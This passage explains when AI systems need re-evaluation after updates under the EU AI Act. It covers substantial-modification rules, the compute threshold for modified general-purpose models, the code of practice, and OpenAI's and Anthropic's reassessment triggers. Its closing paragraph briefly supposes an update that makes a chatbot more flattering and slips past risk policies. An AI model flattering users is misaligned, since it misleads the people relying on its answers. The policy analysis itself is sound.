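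A CERRE paper argues against a broad definition of "substantial modification" because it could discourage providers from improving their systems. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrower definition, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own. The paper also acknowledges the opposite risk, that a series of small updates could gradually defeat the purpose of the rules. It suggests checking periodically whether the updates together amount to a substantial modification. Like a statistical comparison with the original version, this check would detect small changes that add up, though it would create more work for providers.

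*Article 96* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and don't count, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. Lists would help with common cases, but a provider would still need to measure whether retraining had affected compliance.

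### When general-purpose models need new evaluation

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if making the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the company doesn't know that figure, it can use a third of a standard threshold instead. For the most powerful models, the threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The law firm expects few modifications to reach this level.

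A single round of learning from live use would normally fall far below the limit. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a round on 10 billion tokens with a model of 100 billion weights takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than 0.2% of the limit. But if regulators count the rounds together, a model trained this way every five hours would pass the limit after about four months.

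Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, developers of the most powerful models must reassess a released model when they have reason to believe that their earlier case for its safety no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed what it can do. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the reassessment before releasing the new version. They don't have to do a full risk assessment after every update, but they run lighter tests between full assessments, at points they have chosen in advance. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

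Developers' own policies have used similar triggers, though companies revise them often. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models and incremental updates that brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability. A developer can find such an increase only by testing for it, so this trigger depends on simpler tests after smaller updates. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 compared each model with the last one to undergo a full assessment, rather than the last one released. It required a new assessment after a large increase in capability, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The time limit meant that a long series of small updates would eventually lead to a full assessment.

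Both policies were mainly about catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons. An update could make a chatbot more flattering without changing its dangerous abilities, and so trigger neither policy. Users still depend on the developer's ordinary release checks to catch faults like that.
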